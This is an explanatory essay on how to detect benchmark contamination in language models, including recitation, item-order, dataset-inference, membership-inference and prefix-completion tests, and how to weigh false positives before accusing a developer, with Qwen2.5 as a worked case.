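If a model recites a long test item, that is strong evidence of exposure, even if nobody prepared the benchmark for contamination testing. Zhang and colleagues analyse recitation as another ranking test. Let P be the set of prompts the tester tries and U the set of plausible continuations. If all the continuations were about equally likely in advance, a model that had never seen the target would produce it with a probability of at most roughly |P|/|U|. If the target is 50 tokens long and each token has two plausible options, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, continuations, and a tester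 who tries 1,000 prompts has a false-positive rate of at most about one in a trillion.

In practice, nobody can count the plausible continuations, and they are never equally likely. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" has probably not memorised a specific text. The tester therefore has to argue in each case that the text is too long and distinctive to guess and that the prompt revealed little of it. ERNIE's output easily meets this standard, because one HumanEval problem does not determine the next four or a typo in them. A prefix completion test on a school arithmetic problem is weaker evidence, since the first half of the question may leave only a few natural ways to finish it.

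Zhang and colleagues report that earlier studies following these rules found no sign of false positives. But models can't recite most of what they trained on, so a model's failure to reproduce the test is poor evidence that it is uncontaminated.

### The order of the items

Oren and colleagues devised a test for subtler memorisation that works on benchmarks without canaries. Most benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one, but training on the file may teach a model which question follows which.

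In the simplest version, the tester joins all the items into one long text, computes the model's log-probability for it, and repeats this for m random shuffles of the items. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled versions with a higher log-probability than the original) / (m + 1). If the original scores higher than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. Very small p-values would need an impractical number of shuffles. To avoid this, Oren and colleagues divide the benchmark into about 50 blocks of neighbouring items, compare the log-probability of the published order with the average over shuffles within each block, and use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. This version can produce very small p-values with little computation, but its guarantee is approximate and improves as the test uses more data.

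The guarantee depends on the order being arbitrary. If the items carry serial numbers, or similar ones sit next to each other, even a clean model may assign the published order a higher probability. MMLU consists of 57 separate tests, and Oren and colleagues had to set aside 14 of them because the method flagged a control model that could not have seen them. One of these control models was GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. Developers of new benchmarks can remove this weakness by randomly shuffling the items before release and announcing it. The published order then works much like a canary, since it is drawn from an enormous set of possible orders.

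To see how many copies of a test set the method needs, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten test sets. The method detected every test set that appeared at least ten times and none that appeared once, and in a follow-up it became reliable at around four copies. It can't detect a file whose items the developer shuffled before training, or scattered quotations of individual questions. A positive result is therefore evidence that the training data included a copy of the file with the items in their original order.

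Oren and colleagues also tested publicly available models on eight benchmarks, and they set a good example for accusers in how they handled the results. Their clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B, made by the company Mistral, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They noted that this was only borderline after accounting for the number of tests they had run, and they declined to call their results "a direct proof of contamination of specific models".

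### Comparison with fresh tests

The detectors described so far test whether a model was exposed to a benchmark. Comparing the model's score on the benchmark with its score on new questions of the same kind comes closer to testing whether the benchmark score is inflated, but the result is easy to misreport.

GSM1k is the most careful such comparison. Zhang, Da and colleagues, a separate team at the data company Scale AI, describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, without help from any language model, and matched GSM8k's number of solution steps and size of answers. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other volunteers solved about as many problems from each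 set in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have been trained on GSM8k, also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Hugh Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that these results confirm that many models are contaminated, but their own analysis is more cautious. Models that assigned GSM8k's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps between the two scores, though the relationship was loose. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test's text a relatively low probability, so a gap can appear without clear signs of exposure. Exposure can also leave no gap. The Llemma models had no real gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8k items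 in the published training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected training data similar to the benchmark, or had chosen among versions of a model by their benchmark scores.

Matching difficulty by hand is slow and never perfect. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for differences in difficulty statistically, using the scores of other models. It finds the suspect model's rank among reference models on the new test, then looks up the score that corresponds to the same rank on the original test. The estimated inflation is the suspect model's actual score on the original test minus this predicted score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test, which predicts 37% on the original, but it actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. To get a p-value, the method repeats the calculation many times with random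 resamples of the questions and the reference models.

A tiny p-value shows that an excess score is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show what caused the excess. ConStat found that Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 39 points higher on GSM8k than predicted from its result on another mathematics test, MathQA. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in answer format caused the gap. GSM8k lets a model write out its reasoning, while the version of MathQA they used requires it to choose an option immediately. A comparison with reworded or newly generated GSM8k questions avoids that particular problem.

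Dekoninck and colleagues also define contamination as inflated performance, whatever the cause, and so report "contamination" in named models from Mistral, Meta and the Chinese company 01.AI. Their definition suits a buyer, who needs to know whether a score will carry over to new questions. But most readers take the word to mean that the developer trained on the test. Anyone naming a company based on ConStat should write that the model's score was higher than its results on similar questions predict, and should not claim that the model saw the test.

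### Pooling many weak signals

Dataset inference tests whether a model trained on a whole collection of texts. In Maini and colleagues' version, the owner supplies the suspect texts and comparable private texts that the model can't have seen. The tester computes 52 membership scores for each text and uses half of the texts to learn which combination of scores best separates the two groups. The tester then applies that combination to the other half and uses a t-test to check whether the groups differ. The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the suspect texts. In trials on the open Pythia models, 1,000 texts were enough to identify all 20 parts of the training data, with no false alarms.

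The method needs two sets of documents that differ only in whether the model saw them, and such sets are hard to build. Banaei and colleagues show how closely the sets must match. They repeated the last stage of OLMo 2's training after adding one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs, then compared the result with the original model. Training on some scientific papers also made the held-out papers more probable, and this side effect was larger than the extra gain from training on a paper directly. A pooled test that compared unseen papers with posts from a question-and-answer website therefore almost always wrongly reported that the model had trained on the papers.

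Comparing each document with its own partner gave an 80% chance of detecting the training with just 13 pairs, at a 5% false-positive rate. This required a second model whose training was identical except for the added documents, and no outsider has such a model. The test needed 14 pairs with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with an earlier published version of OLMo 2. For most closed models, an outsider has nothing comparable to any of these three comparison models.

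Some closed models don't reveal token probabilities either. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the suspect model on part of the collection and measuring how far its outputs shift on the rest, since outputs shift more for texts the model has already seen. This avoids the need for token probabilities where a company lets customers fine-tune its model, but the tester still has to know how far the outputs would have shifted for unseen texts.

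The size of the benchmark matters too. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) estimates that a test with a 5% false-positive rate needs about (2.486 / (α × e))² items for an 80% chance of detecting contamination. Here α is the share of items the model saw, and e is the average difference between seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the detector's score. If e is 0.5 and the model saw every item, 25 items are enough. If it saw a tenth of them, the test needs about 2,500, but GPQA-Diamond has only 198. The formula is only a rough guide, because its estimates were off in all nine of the paper's direct trials. Even so, a pooled test that finds nothing may have had too few items.

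### Single items, and how a developer can answer

Membership inference on a single item is the weakest evidence. The simplest version flags a text if the model assigns it a probability above some threshold, so it also flags any text that is easy to predict. Min-K% is meant to avoid this by using only the text's least probable tokens, on the theory that a model seldom assigns a very low probability to any token in a text it was trained on. Other methods compare the text's probability with how much a file-compression program can shrink it, or with its probability under a second model.

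Even with their twin model for comparison, Banaei and colleagues could identify only a small fraction of the documents that appeared once in OLMo 2's training data. They conclude that the error rate is "unacceptable for an individual accusation". *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) offers a formal guarantee by calibrating the detector on texts known to be absent from the training data. This helps when those texts resemble the tested items that the model was not trained on, so the difficulty becomes choosing suitable texts.

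One good answer for a developer accused on such evidence is that the detector may also flag items the model never trained on. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an auditor presents flagged items. The company then finds or generates similar items that it can't have trained on, and asks the judge to run the detector on those. In their experiments with image models, the detectors flagged many of these similar items too, at rates up to several thousand times the overall false-positive rate. They conclude that the detectors recognise kinds of item that a model has memorised, but not the exact item. An arithmetic question from a benchmark may have thousands of similar questions in ordinary textbooks.

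*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tests remain unreliable even when close variants count as members, because someone who can add text to the training data can make the test give the wrong answer about a chosen item.

A developer can refute a true claim that its model was trained on a particular item. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) forge a training log by replacing each batch of data that contains the disputed item with another batch that changes the model in almost the same way. The forged log shows how the developer could have produced almost the same model without the item. On two standard sets of small images, this worked for at least 98.8% and 87.8% of the training items. It failed for unusual items, which suggests that a claim based on a random canary would be much harder to refute,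 though results for small image models may not carry over to large language models.

### When a pooled test is good enough

Zhang and colleagues set a standard for convincing a judge, and researchers routinely publish results that fall short of it. An error rate that nobody can bound may still be low, and a carefully matched pooled test is much better than a guess. Banaei and colleagues think a few dozen documents can support the claim that a developer used a collection, provided the comparison texts and the reference model are close enough. Rezaei and Liu would use membership tests during an investigation to decide where to look for more evidence, but not as the sole basis for a prosecution.

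This defence of pooled tests works well for open models. A researcher who has the data and the training recipe can train models without the disputed items, or at least find a close reference model, to learn how the detector behaves under the null hypothesis. The defence also works for studies that cover many models and name no developer, and for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Shihab and colleagues add a useful check for all such work, testing whether a program that reads only the texts can tell the suspect items from the comparison items. If it can, the detector may be responding to the same differences.

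It works much less well for a claim about one closed model. If some accident of training makes that model respond to the test's questions as if it had trained on them, adding more questions from the same test may only make the wrong answer look more certain. A public accusation can also harm the company nearly as much as a court judgment, even though no judge has examined the method. Calibration on known negatives doesn't remove either problem. A pooled result is a good reason to look for verbatim reproduction or to ask the developer to search its data, but on its own it can't support an unqualified claim of exposure against a named company.

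Benchmark authors could change this with little effort. *Excess Separability* recommends that they withhold a randomly chosen part of the items from general release from the start. Because the split is random, a tester could compute exactly how often a clean model would favour the public items by a given margin, much as with a canary. A large enough difference would show that publishing those items had affected the model, and the tester could say so about a closed model without knowing anything about how its developer trained it.

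## Measuring how often the detector is wrong

A detector that worked well in the paper that introduced it may fail on the model an accuser wants to test. Before relying on it, the accuser should try it on cases where the answer is known. Known negatives (texts the model can't have seen) show how often the detector raises a false alarm, and known positives (texts the model did train on) show how often it misses. Both should match the benchmark in subject, style and length. The trial should also use no more items than the benchmark has, because a detector that works on 10,000 documents may be useless on 200 questions. The trial models should be similar to the accused one in size and post-training. These trials can't bound the error rate for a closed model, but they can show that a detector is too unreliable to use.

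In a small trial, Shihab and colleagues continued training Pythia-160M, a small open model, on text that included four copies of each of 200 SQuAD items, and they held back 200 other items. They repeated this five times, each time also training a matching clean model without the items. Exact copies left the clearest traces, followed by paraphrases and then by items with their words shuffled. Models that had seen only the answers seemed to show traces too, but comparison with the clean models showed that the extra training alone had produced that signal, which would otherwise have been mistaken for evidence of contamination.

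### Three detectors on 25 models

Shihab and colleagues cite a June 2026 audit that tested three published detectors on 25 models, including the open OLMo 2 and several specialised models for medicine and for Polish. Of the detectors' 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct.

A share of correct verdicts reveals little about false alarms, because it depends on how many of the texts the models had really trained on. OLMo 2's developers trained it on the training split of GSM8K but, according to the auditors, not on GSM8K's test split or on either split of MMLU or of DROP, a reading test. With three sizes of the model, that makes 18 cases, and a detector that always answered "not trained" would have been right in 15 of them. The three detectors were right in 12, 13 and 9. (GSM8K's test split was too small for one of them to run on.)

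The detectors made different kinds of errors. Maini and colleagues' version of dataset inference needs unseen texts for comparison, so the auditors used each benchmark's test split. It correctly flagged GSM8K's training split in all three sizes of OLMo 2, but it also wrongly flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP in all three, most likely because a benchmark's training and test questions differ slightly in difficulty or style. On the medical models, it missed the training split of MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, every time.

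Post-hoc dataset inference replaces the unseen texts with synthetic ones, written by a language model trained to imitate the suspect collection. A benchmark holds too little text to train a good imitator. Given one real and one synthetic passage, a program with no information about the suspect model could pick out the real one 79 to 90% of the time, so the detector was mostly measuring the difference between real and synthetic text. On posts from the website Hacker News, it was wrong in all eight cases, clearing the posts that four Pythia models had trained on and flagging the ones they hadn't. When the auditors repeated the test with imitators trained on nearly the whole collection, the detector got all eight right. A detector's published error rates can therefore be accurate but not apply to a benchmark.

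The third detector, CoDeC, measures how a model's confidence about an item changes when the prompt also contains other items from the same dataset. It ranked broad groups of text correctly, with pre-training sources highest and unseen benchmarks lowest. But it gave the training and test splits of the same dataset nearly the same score, so it can't distinguish legitimate training from contamination.

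The auditors also tested models whose training data is not public: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Dataset inference flagged most of the families on at least some benchmarks. Gemma 3 was the only family it did not flag on GSM8K, and the auditors infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that benchmark's training split. Even that cautious inference seems generous, because the same detector missed real training on MedQA-USMLE in every medical model. The flags against Alibaba and Meta are no more reliable, because the detector also flagged two benchmarks that OLMo 2 never trained on. These tests concerned training splits, which anyone may use, so even if every flag were correct, it would be wrong to report that the audit had caught two companies contaminating their models.

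The auditors ran the detectors with default settings, so careful tuning might improve them. An accuser who tunes a detector has to measure its errors again, on texts that weren't used for the tuning.

### False alarms in prefix completion

A prefix completion test can give much stronger evidence, but only if the missing text is hard to guess. In *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), Anand, a researcher at Meta, measured how often the test is wrong when the missing text is easy to guess. Anand ran the test on seven open models with MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Each model received the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem's words and continued the text.

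Anand scored the continuations in two ways. The first was exact match, which requires the model to reproduce the missing words, apart from trivial differences in formatting. The second was ROUGE-L, a looser measure of how many words the continuation shares with the original in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1, and Anand flagged any problem that scored 0.75 or above.

The ROUGE-L rule flagged models more often when fewer words were missing. With 60% of each problem shown, it flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's models, on 31.5% of the problems with eight or fewer words missing, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Five of the seven models had no flags on the longer endings. Short endings are common in MATH-500 (36% of the problems have eight or fewer words missing at this point), and they accounted for between 49% and 73% of all flags.

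Stock phrasing explains some of the test's flags, but removing it won't fix the test. Anand found "Express your answer as a common fraction" 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training data, and a model that has learned the phrase can finish many problems it has never seen. Before the main experiment, Anand predicted that allowing for wording that problems have in common would remove at least 30% of the flags, but it removed only 21%. Most of the short endings were predictable because the problem itself determined them, for instance when the last words restate a quantity already defined in the problem.

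As known negatives, Anand used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. These rates are per item and cover all seven models together:

| Share of the problem shown | Exact match | ROUGE-L of 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

Exact matching also produced no false positives when the models were given only 40% of each problem. It failed at 80% because AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left for the model to complete.

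True known negatives were hard to find. Two of the model families, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, are recent enough to have trained on the 2025 problems, and similar versions of several of those problems were online before the contest. Anand therefore also reported separate results for the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. With 80% of the text shown, exact matching still flagged 6.2% of them, and every model reproduced at least one ending it could not have seen.

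To separate memorization from guessing, Anand compared each model's completions with those of models from other families on the same problems. A flag counted as specific to one model if that model scored at least 0.75 and the median score of the other families' models was below 0.5. At a 60% prefix, counting only these flags reduced the flagged share of MATH-500 from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 14.6% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The remaining share was at most 1.6% for every other model.

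The remaining flags for Qwen2.5 do look like memory. As the prefix grew from 40% to 80%, the total share of flagged problems for the 7B model rose from 13.0% to 35.8%, as expected when the endings become easier to guess, but the share specific to that model rose only from 9.8% to 12.0%. This comparison can also hide real contamination. If all the developers trained on the same leaked problem, all their models will complete it, and the comparison will remove the flag.

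### Turning an error rate into a number of flags

At a false-positive rate of 2.1% per item, the detector would flag about ten problems on a 500-problem benchmark for a model that has seen none of them. An accuser who writes that a model "reproduced ten test questions" may be describing an uncontaminated model. The rate also varies between models. The same rule flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four of the 60 AIME problems, or 6.7%, which would mean about 33 false flags on 500 problems. The rule flagged 113 MATH-500 problems for that model, so guessing might explain a good part of them but probably not all.

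A detector that flags none of 60 unseen problems could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 5%. If its true rate per item is p, the chance of no flags in 60 problems is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. At that rate, the detector would falsely flag about 25 of 500 unseen problems. Bringing the upper limit below 1% takes about 300 unseen problems with none flagged.

Anand reports a tighter upper limit of 0.9% for exact matching at the shorter prefixes by counting each of the seven models' attempts at the 60 problems separately, for a total of 420. But these attempts are not independent. If one model can guess a problem's ending, the others probably can too, so 420 attempts at 60 problems provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 420 problems.

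The false accusation rate per model is even harder to measure. An accusation concerns a whole model, so the relevant rate is how often the complete procedure, including the rule for deciding how many flags are too many, accuses a clean model. By the same calculation, someone who tries the procedure on seven clean models and gets no false accusations can't rule out a rate of 35%. Few accusers will have even seven models they know are clean.

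A false-positive rate measured on one set of problems may not carry over to another. Given the first 60% of each problem, the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family exactly reproduced between 1.2% and 3.0% of the MATH-500 endings, but none of the AIME endings. They may have been trained on a few of the MATH-500 problems, or MATH-500 may be easier to complete, in which case AIME understates the false-positive rate. An accuser who can't tell which explanation is right should assume the higher rate.

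### What survives of the claim about Qwen2.5

The best-known use of prefix completion against a named developer's models followed an unexpected result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model. Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, normally rewards a model for correct answers, but researchers found that this model also improved when the rewards were random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model had memorised the test and that almost any further training helped it retrieve the answers.

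They ran prefix completion tests on Qwen2.5 models and, for comparison, on Meta's Llama 3.1. These are the shares of problems that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text. The last two sets are newer than all three models, so they are known negatives.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
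| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even allowing for false positives, there is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was exposed to MATH-500. The model reproduced the endings of 273 problems. The detector found no matches among 130 known negatives. Its false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.3% per item, but that would explain only 11 or 12 of the 273 matches. Even if all of Llama's 19 matches were guesses and Qwen guesses equally well, more than 250 would remain unexplained. Some completions are also hard to explain as guesses. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of a question about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, although nothing in those words suggests 2²⁴.

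Anand agrees that exact matching held up at this prefix length and doesn't dispute that Qwen2.5 is contaminated. Anand's experiment, which used different models in the family, adds some support because it also found a signal specific to Qwen2.5, though a much weaker one.

The figures for an 80% prefix are less reliable. In Wu and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems exactly and Llama completed three, although both models predate the contest. If the accusation had rested on the 80% figures, Alibaba could have cited these false alarms as a good defense.

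The evidence also differs by model and benchmark, and doesn't cover everything that people have since said about Qwen2.5. On MinervaMath, which has longer endings, Qwen2.5-Math-7B matched one of 272 problems, so the results give no reason to accuse Alibaba over that benchmark. Wu and colleagues are inconsistent about how sure they are. They write in their introduction that the results "confirm" contamination, but later that the benchmarks "may suffer" from it.

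Their explanation of the random rewards is also more doubtful than the exposure claim. They generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and found that random rewards brought no reliable improvement on them, which they take to rule out the rival theory that Qwen is good at mathematics. But the new problems were long sums with decimal answers, so novelty wasn't the only way they differed from competition problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 did well on two parts of a reasoning benchmark that showed no contamination, so a strong result doesn't have to come from a leak. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation and reports the same pattern in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations and calls the question open. None of them changes the finding that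 Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the 273 endings.

The Decoder's headline *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* went further than any of these papers by attributing all of the models' mathematical ability to memorization. Wu and colleagues write that, based on the new problems, Qwen2.5 appears to be better at mathematics than Llama 3.1. The exposure claim is well supported, but the word "only" turns it into an inflation claim, which the paper contradicts.

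Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also accused Alibaba's next generation of models, on weaker evidence, in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They describe prefix completion as a "high-precision" signal. In their main comparison, they showed the models the first 80% of each problem and checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. Qwen3-14B-Base gave the right answer for 58.2% of MATH-500 and for none of AIME 2025. But a model that sees 80% of a problem can sometimes infer the rest and solve it. AIME problems are also harder than most of MATH-500, so a good mathematician who had never seen either test would show a gap in the same direction.

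Tu and colleagues included SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a useful control. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama there, which counts against the idea that Qwen is just better at finishing questions in general. But the listed models completed 12% to 23% of SimpleQA questions exactly, so even a large number of matches can be normal at this prefix length.

Anand found almost no recall specific to Qwen3, but tested smaller versions that had been trained further. These results concern different models, so they don't contradict each other. "Qwen3 is contaminated" is therefore too broad a claim, and an accuser has to name the version.

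Alibaba does not appear to have answered the accusation in public, and The Decoder printed no reply from the company. Ten months before the accusation, however, the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) described the company's precautions. According to the report, the team searched its pre-training data for overlaps with tests including GSM8K and MATH. It removed any sample that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a test item if the longest sequence the two had in common also passed a set threshold. The team also removed problems from MATH's own training split that were too similar to the test.

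If that account is accurate, the filter failed on a large scale, which is some support for a responsibility claim. The filter's existence is also evidence against intent, since a company that wanted the test in its data would have had little reason to build one. Outsiders can't check whether the filter worked as described. The first 16 indicators in Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which covers the later Qwen3 models, concern training data. Alibaba gets points on only three of them: the sources of synthetic data, its purpose and the total amount of data. Alibaba could settle much of the dispute by searching its own data for the 273 problems and publishing the result.

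### A clean result does not clear a developer

False negatives matter to an accuser too, because accusations usually involve a comparison. A report that names one company and presents its rivals as clean makes a claim about each of those rivals.

Two of the models in Anand's experiment show how easily that can go wrong. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that completed 54.6% of MATH-500 in Wu and colleagues' test. The fine-tuned model exactly completed 2.6%, no more than unrelated models did, and a smaller sibling completed 1.2%. The fine-tuning may have erased the memorized problems, or only the tendency to reproduce them, leaving the higher score intact. Anand treats the result as consistent with a false negative, but not as proof of one.

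Anand also tried to check the test against real training data, using OLMo 2's published data as a stand-in for that of its successor, Olmo 3. Of the 346 MATH-500 problems long enough to search, 183 had a 15-word passage from the middle of the problem in that data. But the test did not flag Olmo 3 more often on the exposed problems. It flagged one of the 28 that also appeared in a separate collection of web text, and 16 of the 163 that appeared in neither source. Because Olmo 3's developers had removed MATH problems from part of its training data, this comparison can't show how many real exposures the test missed. It does suggest that the test's flags for this model came mostly from guessable endings.

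A pooled test can miss contamination because the benchmark is small. Suppose the benchmark has 500 items, and seen and unseen items differ on average by half a standard deviation of the detector's score. By Shihab and colleagues' sample-size formula, the test has an 80% chance of detecting contamination only if the model saw at least 22% of the items. If a developer had trained on 50 of the 500, the test would probably miss it. Shihab and colleagues got more reliable estimates by simulating the planned test on texts they already knew to be seen or unseen. Someone who reports finding no contamination should also report how much the test could have detected.

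Later training can also make contamination harder to detect, as Wang, Li and colleagues found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025).

For these reasons *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result that holds only for the method used and the access the tester had. A fair table of results would therefore report this result as "not detected" rather than "clean".

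### Controls to run before accusing anyone

Most of the necessary checks cost little compared with the harm of a false accusation. Before an accuser relies on a behavioural test, they should have done the following:

- **Fixed the procedure in advance.** This includes the exact model version, the scoring rule, the threshold and the number of flags that would count as a positive result. Anand registered four predictions before the main experiment and reported the one that failed.
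- **Tested known negatives.** They should be newer than the model and similar to the benchmark in style and length. The accuser should publish how many there were, the false-positive rate per item and the highest rate the result still allows.
- **Tested known positives.** An open model that has trained on similar items will do. If the detector misses those, its silence about another model means nothing.
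- **Tried the whole procedure on clean models.** Only this gives any idea of the false-positive rate per model, and the models should have had the same kinds of training as the suspect.
- **Run other model families on the same items.** If unrelated models complete a question equally well, the completion is poor evidence against any one of them, though it doesn't clear them either.
- **Made the missing text hard to guess.** For prefix completion, Anand recommends showing at most 60% of a problem, preferring exact matches and requiring at least 15 missing words, or else reporting the flags by length.
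- **Compared like with like.** In a pooled test, the wording alone should not reveal which items are the suspect ones. Six of Shihab and colleagues' own trials failed this check, because the seen and unseen texts came from different collections.
- **Counted independent items.** Ten answers to one question, or ten near-copies of it, are one piece of evidence.
- **Kept a record that others can check.** *EvalSafetyGap* lists what it should contain: what exactly is supposed to have leaked, what access the tester had, which texts served for calibration, how the tester analysed false positives, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training cut-off.

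## Working out how likely the accusation is to be true

The probability that an accusation is true depends partly on how common contamination is, so even an accurate false-positive rate isn't enough to calculate it. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on membership inference, describe that rate as the probability of falsely accusing the developer. This is correct if the developer's model is clean, but the accuser doesn't know whether it is. The accuser needs to know what share of the developers a detector flags have contaminated models.

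### From an error rate to a probability

In a hypothetical example, a detector catches 60% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 20 of 100 models are contaminated, it flags 12 of them and 4 of the 80 clean ones, so 75% of its flags are right. If only 5 are contaminated, it flags 3 of them and, on average, 4.75 of the 95 clean ones, so only about 39% of its flags are right. Someone who named every flagged developer would then be wrong more often than not.

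Bayes' rule is the general form of the calculation, and it is simplest with odds:

odds of contamination after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the detector's chance of flagging a contaminated model divided by its chance of flagging a clean one, here 60% / 5% = 12. If 20 models in 100 are contaminated, the probability of contamination before the flag, called the prior, is 20%, and the odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 12 gives 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The table shows illustrative probabilities of contamination after a flag.

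| Likelihood ratio | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 12 | 39% | 75% | 92% |
| 36 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 100 | 84% | 96% | 99% |

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, gives an extreme example of how a rare match can mislead. A witness sees a killer who is one-legged, left-handed, entirely bald and extremely tall, and the defendant fits the description. Only one man in ten million does. But if there are a billion men in the world, 100 of them fit it, so without other evidence the probability that the defendant is the killer is 1%. Someone who scans thousands of models for a rare pattern and accuses whichever one shows it risks the same mistake.

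Membership inference researchers were slow to allow for this. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, complained that earlier papers had not reported how often their methods flagged samples the model was not trained on, although most samples in practice are of that kind. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, proposed judging a method by how many training items it catches while wrongly flagging, say, no more than one unseen item in a thousand. Most earlier methods did badly on that measure. A detector that catches 10% of contaminated models and flags 0.1% of clean ones has a likelihood ratio of 100. It would miss most contaminated models, but a positive result from it would be a much better basis for an accusation than one from the detector that catches 60%.

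The prior is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody knows what share of models is contaminated with a given benchmark. It also depends on the claim. The probability that a model has trained on at least a few items from a benchmark that has circulated on the web for years may be well over half. OpenAI, for instance, found that all three models it questioned had trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The probability that a model has trained on a whole test set must be lower, and for a benchmark whose creators never published the questions it should be close to zero. An honest accuser will try several priors and report how high the prior has to be for the accusation to hold.

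The false-positive rate is also uncertain, and could still be 35% after seven trials on clean models with no false accusations. At that rate, a detector that catches 60% of contaminated models would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, so a flag would raise a 20% prior probability of contamination to 30%.

Showing that a model trained on a benchmark's test data does little to show that the developer intended it. If, for illustration, one in ten exposures were deliberate, someone certain that a model had trained on the test should still put the probability of intent at about 10%, unless they also had evidence from inside the company.

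### Many tests and one flag

Suppose an outsider tests an uncontaminated model on ten benchmarks, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Maini and colleagues use a looser threshold of 10% for dataset inference, which would raise that chance to about 65%.

Tests of one model are rarely independent, because the same quirk can affect several results. A completely clean record is therefore more likely than the calculation suggests, but false alarms also tend to come in groups. Three flags for one developer may look like three separate pieces of evidence when they all have the same cause.

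The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests and a threshold of 0.5% for each, the chance of any false alarm stays at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold also makes the detector miss more contamination. By the approximation behind Shihab and colleagues' sample-size formula, a test with an 80% chance of detecting contamination at the 5% threshold has only about a 46% chance at 0.5%. But a flag at the stricter threshold is stronger evidence of contamination, with a likelihood ratio of about 92 instead of 16.

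Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, which *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* defines as the expected share of false discoveries among everything the method flags. The paper notes that guaranteeing a limit on this rate is hard because the scores of unseen items follow an unknown distribution and depend on one another. The rate suits a survey better than an accusation. If a researcher publishes a list of 20 flagged developers with a false discovery rate of 10%, on average two of them will be innocent. That may be acceptable to readers who want to know how widespread contamination is, but the two developers have still been wronged, however accurate the rest of the list is. Anyone who intends to name companies should use the stricter correction.

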